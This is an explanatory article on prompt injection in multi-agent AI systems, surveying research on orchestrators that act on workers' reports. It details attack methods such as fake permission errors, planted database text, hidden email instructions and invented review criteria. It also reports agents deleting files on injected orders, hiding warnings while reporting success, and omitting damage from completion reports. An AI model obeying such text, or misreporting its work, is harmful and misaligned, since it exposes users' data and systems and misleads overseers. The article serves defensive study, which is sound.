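# Orchestrator agents that must reason over untrusted text from their workers

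## When an orchestrator has to read what its workers write

An orchestrator is an AI agent that plans a task, assigns parts of it to other AI agents, called workers, and decides which consequential actions to take. One worker may search the web while another reads an inbox, and each reports back. Orchestrators and workers both run on large language models (LLMs), programs that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Workers often read text that strangers wrote, and the orchestrator, which has the power to take actions such as paying out money or deleting records, acts on their reports.

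*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies attacks on orchestration in a system with a typical division of labour. The orchestrator picks the workers, sets the scope of each job and decides what to verify, adopt and execute, but it cannot inspect the workspace. It receives the user's request, a roster of workers, the evidence they return and some session history. An orchestrator like this gets nearly all its information about the state of the task from the workers' reports.

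Suppose an online shop runs its support desk this way, and a customer writes in with three paragraphs. In the first, she says her card statement shows two charges of €64.90 for order 48213. In the second, she says the checkout page froze, she pressed the button again, and her bank lists one of the charges as pending. In the third, she asks for the money back before Friday, when her rent is due, and says she still wants the lamp. What should the orchestrator receive from the worker that reads this?

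### Tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools (search the inbox, look up an order, issue a refund) and writes an ordinary program that runs a tool when the model requests it in an agreed format. This request is known as a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting loop. The model receives the whole conversation so far and either answers or makes a tool call; the program appends the tool's result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "tool", but the software joins all the messages into a single string before the model processes them.

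That single string makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text that someone puts in content an AI system reads, in order to make the system depart from its assigned task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as computing *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the data the application adds, and ‖ means that one text directly follows the other. Here *p* is the shop's instruction to deal with the message and *d* is the message. A dishonest customer could add a fourth paragraph, addressed to the AI system rather than the staff, that asks for refunds on other people's orders. Nothing in the computation stops the model from treating that paragraph as part of its task.

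Databases once had a very similar problem. Many websites pasted visitors' text directly into queries written in SQL, the standard database language, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change what the query did. Parameterised queries fixed this. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder, and the database works out the query's structure before filling the placeholder with the visitor's text, so the text can only be a value, whatever it contains.

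Language models have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the difference to grammar. SQL has formal rules that let a parser tell a command from a value, but English has no rule that distinguishes an order to the reader from a report of someone else's order.

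Developers, including OpenAI, train models to make the distinction, but OpenAI still expects attackers to keep developing new injections. This training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text but can't guarantee that it won't. Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in data would also prevent it from completing some legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injection, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox. An agent that refuses can't finish the job. Similarly, the customer's third paragraph is almost entirely requests, and the shop wants its system to take them seriously.

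*AgentSys* (2026) points out that an injected instruction also stays in the context for all later steps, because each turn of the loop includes everything before it. If an orchestrator reads a hostile ticket, that ticket is still in its context when it handles the next customer in the same session.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. David C relays a simpler version from an online exchange between two developers, which is that a model that processes a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. A customer may not grant herself a refund, so a model that reads her message should not be able to grant one either. This is a problem for an orchestrator whose job is to grant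 refunds.

### The dual LLM pattern

In April 2023 Simon Willison, the programmer who had named prompt injection the year before, proposed a way to keep the powers and the reading apart. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, uses two models and one ordinary program. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools; in a multi-agent system this is the orchestrator. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it may go wrong at any moment. The controller, which contains no AI, passes messages between the two and runs the tool calls. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the name "orchestrator" to this program, an easy source of confusion.)

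Suppose the shop's manager asks for the newest customer message to be summarized for the billing team. The pattern works as follows.

1. The orchestrator requests the newest message and asks the controller to store it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the three paragraphs and stores them. The orchestrator learns only that `$VAR1` now has a value.
3. The orchestrator requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
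4. The orchestrator requests an email to billing with `$VAR2` as its body. The controller swaps the name for the summary at the moment of sending.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are opaque variables, which the orchestrator can pass on but cannot read. The manager's request determined both the choice to summarise and the recipient before any customer text was involved, so a hostile fourth paragraph could not have changed either. The orchestrator can forward a message in this form, file it, have it translated, show it to staff or send a standard acknowledgement. It cannot tell whether the message is about money or a broken lamp, so it cannot pick the right team or issue a refund.

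Opaque variables protect the orchestrator's choice of actions but not the contents of the variables. The billing clerk still reads a summary that an attacker may have shaped, and Willison warned from the start that such text could lead a person to do something harmful. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a subtler gap, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan stays intact. The shop would run the same risk if it took the address for a refund receipt from the body of the message instead of the customer's account.

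In 2023, Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Letting typed values through

The 2023 post contained one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and then pass it to the privileged model. Jacob and colleagues built this exception into a general method. Their quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the application's designer vetted beforehand, but not free text. Such a link is a typed channel. The argument for it is that an instruction needs some free wording, and none of these types allows any. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists, since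 a long enough row of numbers could encode a sentence.

For the double charge, a designer might define three fields, and the orchestrator would receive category = duplicate charge, urgency = high, and order number = 48213. It could then look up the order in the shop's payment records, check whether it was charged twice, refund one charge if the shop's rules permit, and move the case up the queue.

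The software can guarantee the form of these answers. In constrained decoding, the program that runs the quarantined model blocks any token that would break the agreed format, so a stray sentence cannot appear in the category field. Costa and colleagues also rank types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no values to choices from a list to free text. When a decision depends on one yes/no value, outside text can influence it by at most one bit. With eight categories, three levels of urgency and a five-digit order number, the shop's channel has 2.4 million possible values, or a little over 21 bits. An attacker can steer which of those values arrives, but each is only an ordinary combination of category, urgency and order number.

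Dull values can still be false, since a customer who lies about a double charge produces the same fields as one who tells the truth. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude such misleading input from their threat model. The refund must therefore be based on the payment records, not the category. A message could also give the number of a stranger's order. One remedy is to have the worker return a position in a list of the customer's own orders, drawn from the shop's database. Jacob and colleagues do something similar with file names in a bug-fixing agent, where the quarantined model returns only a file's position in a list built before the run.

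Designers are also constantly tempted to allow some short text, such as a name, a product title or a brief reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an agent could safely take in the names of software functions from untrusted documentation if the names were at most 30 characters long. Willison (2025) doubted this in a blog post about their paper, also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, because a creative attacker can fit something like a command into 30 characters. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Safety in building agents*, recommends structured outputs between agents but adds that structure and isolation greatly reduce the risk without fully removing it.

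The other drawback, which Jacob and colleagues measured in three kinds of agent, is that the fields leave out information. Here they omit the pending charge, the frozen checkout page and the wish to keep the lamp. Each such omission is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. For example, a designer could have added a yes/no field for "wants to keep the order".

### Why a summary stays untrusted

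The third option is to give the orchestrator the worker's summary in plain prose: the checkout page froze and the customer paid twice for order 48213; her bank lists one charge as pending; she wants the money back by Friday and wants to keep the order. The orchestrator can see that an immediate refund might pay her back twice, because a pending charge sometimes lapses by itself. It can also report the frozen page to the engineers and write to her about the Friday deadline. The system's designers did not have to foresee any of these decisions.

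An attacker who can influence what a worker reads can also influence the summary it writes, so the summary isn't trustworthy just because the worker wrote it, even when the same company built both agents. In a 2023 post, Willison warned that a devious enough message could make a model's output carry the same injection onward, perhaps in altered wording, and he told developers to treat everything from the quarantined model as "potentially radioactive". In his later post on the design patterns, he advised assuming that anyone who gets text into the prompt controls the whole output. Narisetty and colleagues accordingly count the outputs of other agents as untrusted, alongside web pages and email.

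Costa and colleagues turn this into a mechanical rule. Their system labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and a model's response inherits the least trusted label among its inputs. They concede that the rule may be too cautious. Most summaries of customer messages are harmless, and other researchers are working on ways to identify which inputs actually shaped a given answer. The label depends on who could have influenced a text, whether or not anyone did, so rewording the text does not change its label.

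Some defences called "dual LLM" give this up by letting the privileged model read the quarantined model's prose summary. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence in shared coding tasks. A compromised agent's success rate fell only from 72% to 48%, while the share of issues the system resolved dropped by 9.2 percentage points. Summaries can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found that two small open-weight models, working on synthetic tasks, invented or overstated permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% of the notes they wrote for their successors. The successors seem to have acted on some of those false approvals.

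### Which form a decision needs

How much of the customer's message the orchestrator needs depends on what it has to decide. It may be able to choose its next action without the text, it may need only an answer from a finite set that the designer fixed in advance, or it may have to read the prose. The same three-paragraph message can fall into any of these cases, depending on the manager's instruction.

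| The orchestrator can choose its next action | Example instruction from the shop's manager | What has to reach the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| without the text | "Send billing a summary of each new message." | an opaque variable |
| with a finite set of answers | "Refund confirmed double charges and send everything else to the right team." | typed fields |
| only by reading prose | "Find out what went wrong for this customer and put it right." | the message or a summary of it |

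Costa and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks that a fixed sequence of actions can solve whatever the data contains and tasks where the planner must first learn something from the data. Their example of the second kind is a request to complete today's items on a to-do list, where the agent cannot know which tools it will need until it knows what the items are.

The table's division between typed fields and prose can shift. A shop that has seen fifty complaints about frozen checkouts can add a field for them, so a decision that used to need prose then needs only a yes or no. But any list of categories also needs a "none of these" entry, and anything put there has to go to a person or to an orchestrator that reads the text.

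## Orchestrators hijacked through worker reports

Many multi-agent systems give the orchestrator whatever its workers write, as plain text. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested what an outsider can do to such a system by controlling one file or webpage that it reads. They used three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and changed the default settings as little as possible. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, except in Crew AI, where the Gemini models did not work.

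### From a file to running code

AutoGen's default team has an orchestrator and separate workers for opening files, browsing the web, writing code and running code. The attack goes through the orchestrator, which directs both the worker that opens a stranger's file and the one that runs programs, so separating those workers does not prevent it.

1. The user asks what a certain file contains. It might be a saved email attachment.
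2. The orchestrator gives the job to the file worker, which opens the file.
3. The file begins with a fake permission error, which claims that nobody can view the contents without running the file as a program. The file worker returns this text to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator tells the code-running worker to run the file. The program inside connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

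The file worker opened the file without any permission problem, and the error message was the file's contents. In most of the webpage versions, the page first gets the agents to download a file of this kind.

Triedman and colleagues wrote three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times for every pairing of model and orchestrator. They counted successes by altering the code-running worker to leave a marker when it would have executed the malicious program.

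### How often the attack worked

When the user asked for the malicious program outright, GPT-4o never ran it. After reading the hostile webpage, GPT-4o ran the program in more than half of the attempts under every orchestrator.

| Model | Refused the user's direct request | Ran the program at the user's direct request | Ran the program after reading the webpage (lowest and highest rate across orchestrators) |
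|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

Triedman and colleagues report that the webpage attack's average success rate across models was 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. The summary figures for AutoGen are probably too low. The model-by-model results for AutoGen's three orchestrators average 67% to 77% for the webpage and 58% to 64% for a local file, but the summary table reverses these figures. In MetaGPT, a direct request worked slightly more often than the webpage, because the Gemini models never refused direct requests.

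The researchers also tested the same multi-agent systems with three prompt injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. They conclude that hijacking the flow of control between agents is a different attack from indirect prompt injection. But the fake error is also a prompt injection in the broad sense of the term. Injections of that period typically told the model to drop its earlier instructions, while the fake error describes an obstacle and how to get past it. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the researchers wrote the fake errors with these systems in mind but used the three templates unchanged.

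Other ways of delivering the text worked less often. In AutoGen, a single page containing both the error and the program succeeded about a fifth of the time, and a screenshot with no machine-readable text succeeded in 27% to 36% of runs. When given a video of the researchers reading the text aloud, the agents occasionally transcribed it and ran the program.

Triedman and colleagues also tested data theft in Crew AI. A successful attack got the agents to compile a profile of the user from stored information, download a script and use it to send the profile away. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked in 37% of runs when the hostile text came from a local file and 27% when it came from the web. Using the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator lowered the rate whichever model the workers used. The researchers suspect that a more capable orchestrator is better at completing an attack with several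 steps. If so, more capable models won't necessarily make these systems safer.

All of these models date from 2024 and the study tested no defences, so its rates are a poor guide to what would happen today. They still show that models that refuse a dangerous request from a user can carry out the same action when a worker's report leads them to it.

### When a worker refuses

Some of the attacks succeeded even though an agent had recognised the danger. In one Crew AI run, the code-running worker noted that executing the file could be a security risk. It wrote and ran a harmless program instead, and reported the output, "Hello, World!". This was not what the user had asked for, so the orchestrator reissued the job, explaining that the file had to be run in order to be read. The run ended with the malicious program executing.

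In an AutoGen run, the coding worker refused to produce malicious code. The file worker then wrote a malicious program itself, with a comment warning readers not to run it, and the code-running worker ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding worker recognized that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warnings. The orchestrator then told it to run the code.

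A worker's refusal stops only that worker at that step. The orchestrator receives it as another report that the job isn't finished, and much of an orchestrator's usefulness comes from finding another way when a step fails. One AutoGen team even explored the rest of a folder unprompted after describing a harmless file, found one of the attack files and ran it.

A developer could have the controller end the task as soon as any worker refuses, but models also refuse harmless requests, so this rule would end legitimate jobs too. It would also have missed the worker that reported success.

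### Why a worker's report carries authority

Triedman and colleagues describe the file worker as a "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program tricked into misusing its privileges. The attacker cannot address the orchestrator directly, but the file worker passes on the attacker's request as its own finding.

It also matters that the request takes the form of an error. The researchers distinguish the content that agents produce from the operational information they exchange about the work, such as error messages, progress updates and notices that a step is complete. Orchestrators rely on this information to choose the next step, and one that ignored errors would be of little use. Both kinds arrive as text in the same report, so an orchestrator can mistake the contents of a file for a statement about the file. At the online shop, a customer could write a message that looks like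 a notice from the payment system, saying that an order will stay locked until someone refunds it.

The fake error also leaves the user's goal unchanged and presents running the file as the way to achieve it. This is a problem for one of the defences that Triedman and colleagues list for future testing, in which an additional agent checks each tool call against the user's task before it runs. A checker that sees the request to read the file and the error message could easily conclude that running the file serves the request.

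Models may also comply more readily with other agents than with people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. Seventeen models complied when the instruction came directly in the prompt, 15 when it came from a poisoned document, and all 18 when another agent passed on the same instruction. Lupinacci and colleagues infer that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy.

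In that experiment, however, the instruction travelled down the hierarchy. An agent that had read the poisoned document assigned a task to a second agent, so the second agent may just have been doing the job it was given. A worker's report goes up to the orchestrator that assigned the work, which is entitled to doubt the result. The experiment supports the idea that models are less cautious with other agents, but it does not measure how much an orchestrator trusts its workers.

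In the simplest version of the Triedman attack, the user asked only to see a file's contents, so the orchestrator did not need to read them. It could have passed them to the user unread in an opaque variable, and the controller could have sent it a fixed code showing whether the file had opened. The fake error would still have appeared on the user's screen and might have fooled the user, but the orchestrator would not have seen it.

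This remedy fails when the obstacle is real and only prose explains it. Suppose the user wants to analyse a dataset, and its notes call for running a setup program first. The orchestrator has to read the notes to find out what to do, and genuine notes call for the same kind of step as the attacker's error.

### Stealing private data with one database entry

The same route through the orchestrator can defeat access controls. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator with two workers, one that answers questions by querying a staff database and one that sends email. The database has a public table and a private table containing employees' Social Security numbers. The database worker can read the private table only when the user has permission, so an attacker without permission can't get the numbers by using the system directly.

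The attacker instead plants text in the public table, in an employee's department field. Later, a manager with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database worker reads the planted text, fetches the Social Security numbers and returns them to the orchestrator with a message that they must be sent to a certain email address. The orchestrator has the email worker send them. The access control works as designed throughout, since an authorised person made the request.

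Naik and colleagues point out that no worker knows the others exist, which limits what a compromised worker can do alone. The database worker cannot contact the email worker, but it can influence that worker through its report to the orchestrator, which knows about both.

The researchers wrote ten attack texts, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that didn't. Some claimed that the manager's request could not proceed until the numbers had been sent, much like the fake permission error. Others appealed to company policy or demanded a fixed format for the answer. The researchers ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. Of the five models tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. A model counted as vulnerable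 if even one attack worked on it, so the result measures how many of the five models were vulnerable, not how often an attacker would succeed.

The department field accepted text of any length, although a company has a limited number of departments. A typed channel that accepted only names from the company's list would have kept an attacker from using this field. It would not help with a field that has to hold free text, and Naik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also submit a customer complaint that the company's software automatically files in a database.

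Security practitioners have reproduced these attacks, for instance in the demonstrations released with Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). Defences have developed more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of research on training teams of agents, describes injections spreading through such teams "as trusted summaries" and finds that the defences in use are mostly ad hoc.

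### Injection between six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured injection through messages between agents separately from injection through documents and tools. Their system analyses company filings with an orchestrator and five workers, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They identified 14 attack routes and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did anything outside its permitted role.

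Injection between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. The most direct form, in which a compromised worker puts instructions in its answer, succeeded in 36%. Injection through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts, and attacks through the user's own input in 19%. Attacks on how the orchestrator coordinates the work, such as making it send a task to an unsuitable worker, succeeded in 28%.

These are the highest rates among three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so the average would be lower. However, Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts against the agents' ordinary instructions and did not adapt them when testing defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to a defence may succeed more often.

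One of their defences restricts each worker to the tools its role requires. No worker in their tests gained access to a tool outside its role, yet the success rate for injection between agents stayed at 31%. This fits the AutoGen results, where the file worker left the dangerous step to another worker that was allowed to take it.

Another defence appears far more effective. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it, and agents set aside any message without a valid signature. Paul and Nandy report that this reduced successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and explain that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But an attacker seems not to need a forgery, because a worker that follows injected instructions can still sign its own report, so a valid signature doesn't rule out outside influence on the content. The record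 of contributors could help if the orchestrator distrusted everything derived from outside text, as in the labelling system of Costa and colleagues, but then it would have to distrust nearly every report on a company filing.

With all four defences in place, including message filters and a monitor for unusual traffic, the overall rate fell from 31.2% to a reported 4.2%. The category results average closer to 3.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

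### Contradicted workers that keep their authority

One advantage an orchestrator with several workers has over a lone agent is that one worker can warn it about another. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, from September 2026, tested whether orchestrators use such warnings. It covered 16 systems built from eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and carries their messages). In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator had four workers. The researchers gave one a hidden goal, such as following an injected instruction or ignoring a risk, and left the other three working for the user.

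When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky worker, the orchestrator still acted on the risky worker's response in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% in the best system to 100% in the worst. Such contradictions were fairly rare. When eight of the systems could choose how many workers to consult, no evidence against any worker appeared in 73.2% of tasks. A high rate did not always mean more harm. Kimi K2.6 acted on the contradicted worker's response every time, yet its runs ended with less harm than those of most other orchestrators.

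One run shows how using a second worker to check the first can fail. The user asked for a summary of Python best practices from a webpage that also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The worker that fetched the page deleted the file and returned the summary. The orchestrator then asked another worker to verify the result. That worker opened the same page, confirmed that the headings and topics were right, and carried out the deletion as well. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user the summary without mentioning the missing file. Only one worker in each task had a hidden goal, so at least one of these two followed the injected instruction without having one. It is unclear from the published account whether either worker told the orchestrator about the deletion, and the orchestrator could not inspect the files itself.

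In another run the orchestrator did receive a warning. The user wanted a market summary from a page that contained an instruction to change a phone number in a contacts file. One worker identified the instruction as an injection. Another had already changed the number, and the orchestrator then assigned that worker to write the summary. The summary was fine, so the orchestrator reported the task as complete, and nobody restored the number.

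In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four workers and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system reversed the damage only 3.9% of the time.

Labels on the workers also influenced the orchestrator. In some tasks, it saw a label stating whether each worker's model belonged to the same family as its own. With truthful labels, it obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels but kept the same models, this rose to 74.6%.

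Proving that the labels are genuine, the obvious remedy, made matters slightly worse in tests with MiniMax M3 as orchestrator. Attested identities raised the score for harm at the end of the task under all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in one and by only 0.2 points in another. The researchers attribute this to proof of identity making a risky worker more credible, which is another reason to be cautious about the signatures that Paul and Nandy recommend.

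*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* found that hiding the labels was the most consistent defence, with improvements in 20 of 24 comparisons, but final harm fell under only one harness and rose slightly under the other two. Requiring a check before any change to the files barely changed final harm and, under one harness, increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

Because of the hidden goals, this benchmark tests how orchestrators handle a bad worker but doesn't measure how often injections produce one. The scores also came from an AI model, whose verdict on whether a contradicted worker had kept its authority matched that of human experts in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

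## Research synthesis from many web sources

In open-ended research, a system should choose what to look for next based on what it has just found. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a deployed example, the Research feature of the company's assistant Claude. The feature searches the web and can also search a user's Google Workspace files. Anthropic calls the orchestrator the lead agent and the workers subagents.

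Suppose the manager of the online shop asks which payment provider to switch to. The system would handle the question roughly like this.

1. The orchestrator plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates workers, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. One might compare fees, another fraud protection, another customer support.
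3. Each worker searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns its findings.
4. The orchestrator reads the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it changes its strategy or creates more workers.
5. Once the orchestrator has written the report, a separate citation agent reads it alongside the documents and attaches sources to the claims.

The orchestrator reads its workers' prose both when it chooses the next searches and when it writes the report. According to Anthropic's post, human testers noticed that the company's early agents tended to choose content farms, sites built to rank highly in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic responded by adding advice on source quality to the agents' prompts. The post is about performance and reliability and doesn't discuss hostile pages.

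### Findings nobody listed in advance

Suppose the worker that looks into customer support finds a forum where several merchants complain that one provider froze their payouts for weeks after a sudden rise in sales. The shop does most of its business in December, so a freeze could matter more than the fees. The orchestrator should now find out whether the other providers do the same.

If the orchestrator had fixed its plan before reading anything, the plan would have no step for frozen payouts. Typed fields for fees, fraud protection and support would have no place for them either. A designer could add a field, but the manager's next question might be about warehouses, which would need a different one. Unlike a support desk, a research system gets a new subject each time. Anthropic gives the same reason for using agents at all: "You can't hardcode a fixed path for exploring complex topics."

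Some research questions repeat the same lookup many times. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator can give each worker a batch of companies and collect the names without reading much prose. The names could even stay in opaque variables until the user sees them.

Anthropic also recommends something close to opaque variables for finished work such as code or charts. The worker stores its output in a file and returns only a reference, which saves tokens and avoids losing information when the output is retold. But an orchestrator that chooses the next search still needs the findings from the last one.

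### Harmful actions and false reports

Outside text can make a research agent do something its user never wanted, such as sending private data to a stranger. It can also make the report false or slanted even when the agent takes only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues make this distinction between an agent that does something harmful, a failure of authorisation, and a chatbot that says something harmful, a failure of content. The defences they survey check an agent's actions against a policy, so they address only failures of authorisation.

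Radware's *ShadowLeak* documents how the security company's researchers used a single email in 2025 to make a deployed research agent, ChatGPT's Deep Research, leak personal data. The attack required the user to have connected the agent to both Gmail and the web. The email looked like ordinary office correspondence, and its formatting could hide the attacker's instructions from a human reader. When the user later asked for a report on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then opened a web address that belonged to the attacker and had the employee's name and home address encoded in it.

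The user saw no sign of this, and the company's network monitoring would not have detected it because the request came from OpenAI's own servers. Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised and refused plain requests to send out personal data. The successful version presented sending the data as a step needed to complete the report, much as the fake permission error in the AutoGen attack presented running a file as the way to read it.

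Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. By its account, OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek also reported the fix in *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, claims that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but it doesn't give the number of trials.

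A check on the agent's actions could have stopped this leak. Radware found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open, so one remedy would be to bar an agent holding private email from opening addresses that appear only in that email. Even with that rule, ordinary searches can reveal private information. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,001 research tasks that combined private documents with the public web. A model that saw only the agents' search queries could infer answers to private questions.

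An action check can't stop a planted page from making the report recommend the wrong payment provider, because the agent only searches, opens pages and writes a report, all of which the user requested. Luo and colleagues point out that defences which fix an agent's plan in advance can still protect actions outside the research, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research itself. A designer can remove most of the dangerous actions by running web research without access to private data or to tools that change anything. The report is still untrusted text, though, and a second orchestrator that acts on it has the same problem.

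### Thirteen words on a forum page

An attacker can influence research reports without a highly ranked website, by posting on sites where members of the public write the content. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from such sites, mostly Reddit. The systems kept retrieving the same few pages, however the user worded the question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

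For each topic, the researchers picked the most frequently retrieved of these pages and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin. They altered the search results in software before the agent received them, so the added text never appeared on the live web. The systems usually received only an excerpt of about 25 words from each page, so the addition made up a large part of the text they received.

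The invented name appeared in 31% of Co-STORM's reports, 37% of STORM's and 22% of OmniThink's. Retrieval partly limited the attack, because the systems retrieved the altered page in only 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, the name appeared in the report 38% to 51% of the time. The rates were similar or moderately lower when the systems received whole Reddit threads and the planted text made up at most 4% of everything retrieved.

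Reports were much harder to influence on some subjects than on others. Recommendations for a fictitious roadside assistance service were easy to get into reports, while an unknown cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports whose agents had seen it. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended or mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports. Zhang and colleagues ran this test after moderators of a supplements forum said people were already trying such attacks there.

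All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be less likely to rely on a name that only one page mentions. The researchers did not attack any commercial product, because that would have required planting falsehoods on the real web. They did check which sources two products cited for the same questions. Pages written by the public made up 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so the products probably differ a lot in their exposure to planted falsehoods.

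Excluding such sites blocks this attack. In Co-STORM, it lowered an automated score for report quality only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this score reflects the loss of ordinary people's first-hand experience. The complaints about frozen payouts, for example, came from this kind of site.

### Planting a criterion

A mention in a report does less harm than a wrong conclusion. Luo and colleagues used 3,520 research runs on newer models (Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3) to test whether planted pages could change an agent's conclusion.

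They built a small artificial web covering 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented models of each. In each group, one model was clearly the best, leading on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker's product ranked third. A single agent ran three rounds of searches, choosing later queries based on what it had read, and then named a top pick. With no attack, it chose the best product every time.

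The attacker could add three pages on three new websites. When these pages called the attacker's product the best overall, the agent read and cited them but nearly always followed the honest pages, which were the majority. It named the attacker's product first in 0% of runs on topics with many honest pages and 6% on topics with few. When the pages also included a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the product, the rates were 5% and 1%, respectively.

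The most successful attack, which Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, used three pages. One was a sensible buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but added that most of them overlook an important measurement. For portable power stations, this was the "Transient Load Stability Index", which the researchers had made up. The guide did not mention the attacker's product, but the other two pages discussed the index and reported that the product led on it by a wide margin. None of the pages contained instructions or called the product the best overall.

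The attack put the attacker's product first in 16% of runs on well-covered topics and 28% on thinly covered ones. The agent searched for the invented measurement in 72% and 88% of runs, respectively, and nearly every report mentioned it. The models differed mainly in how much weight they gave it. DeepSeek mentioned the measurement in all its reports but put the attacker's product first in only 2.5% and 7.5% of runs, while Qwen did so in 22.5% and 47.5%.

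The index and the frozen payouts look the same to an orchestrator. Both are criteria that most reviews leave out, appear on only a few pages, and give good reason to search further. An orchestrator that ignored every such lead would avoid agenda seeding but miss the finding that mattered most to the shop.

Luo and colleagues tried four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek, over both kinds of topic.

| Defence | Attacker's product first, under agenda seeding | Best product first, with no attack |
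|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages that contain instructions to an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
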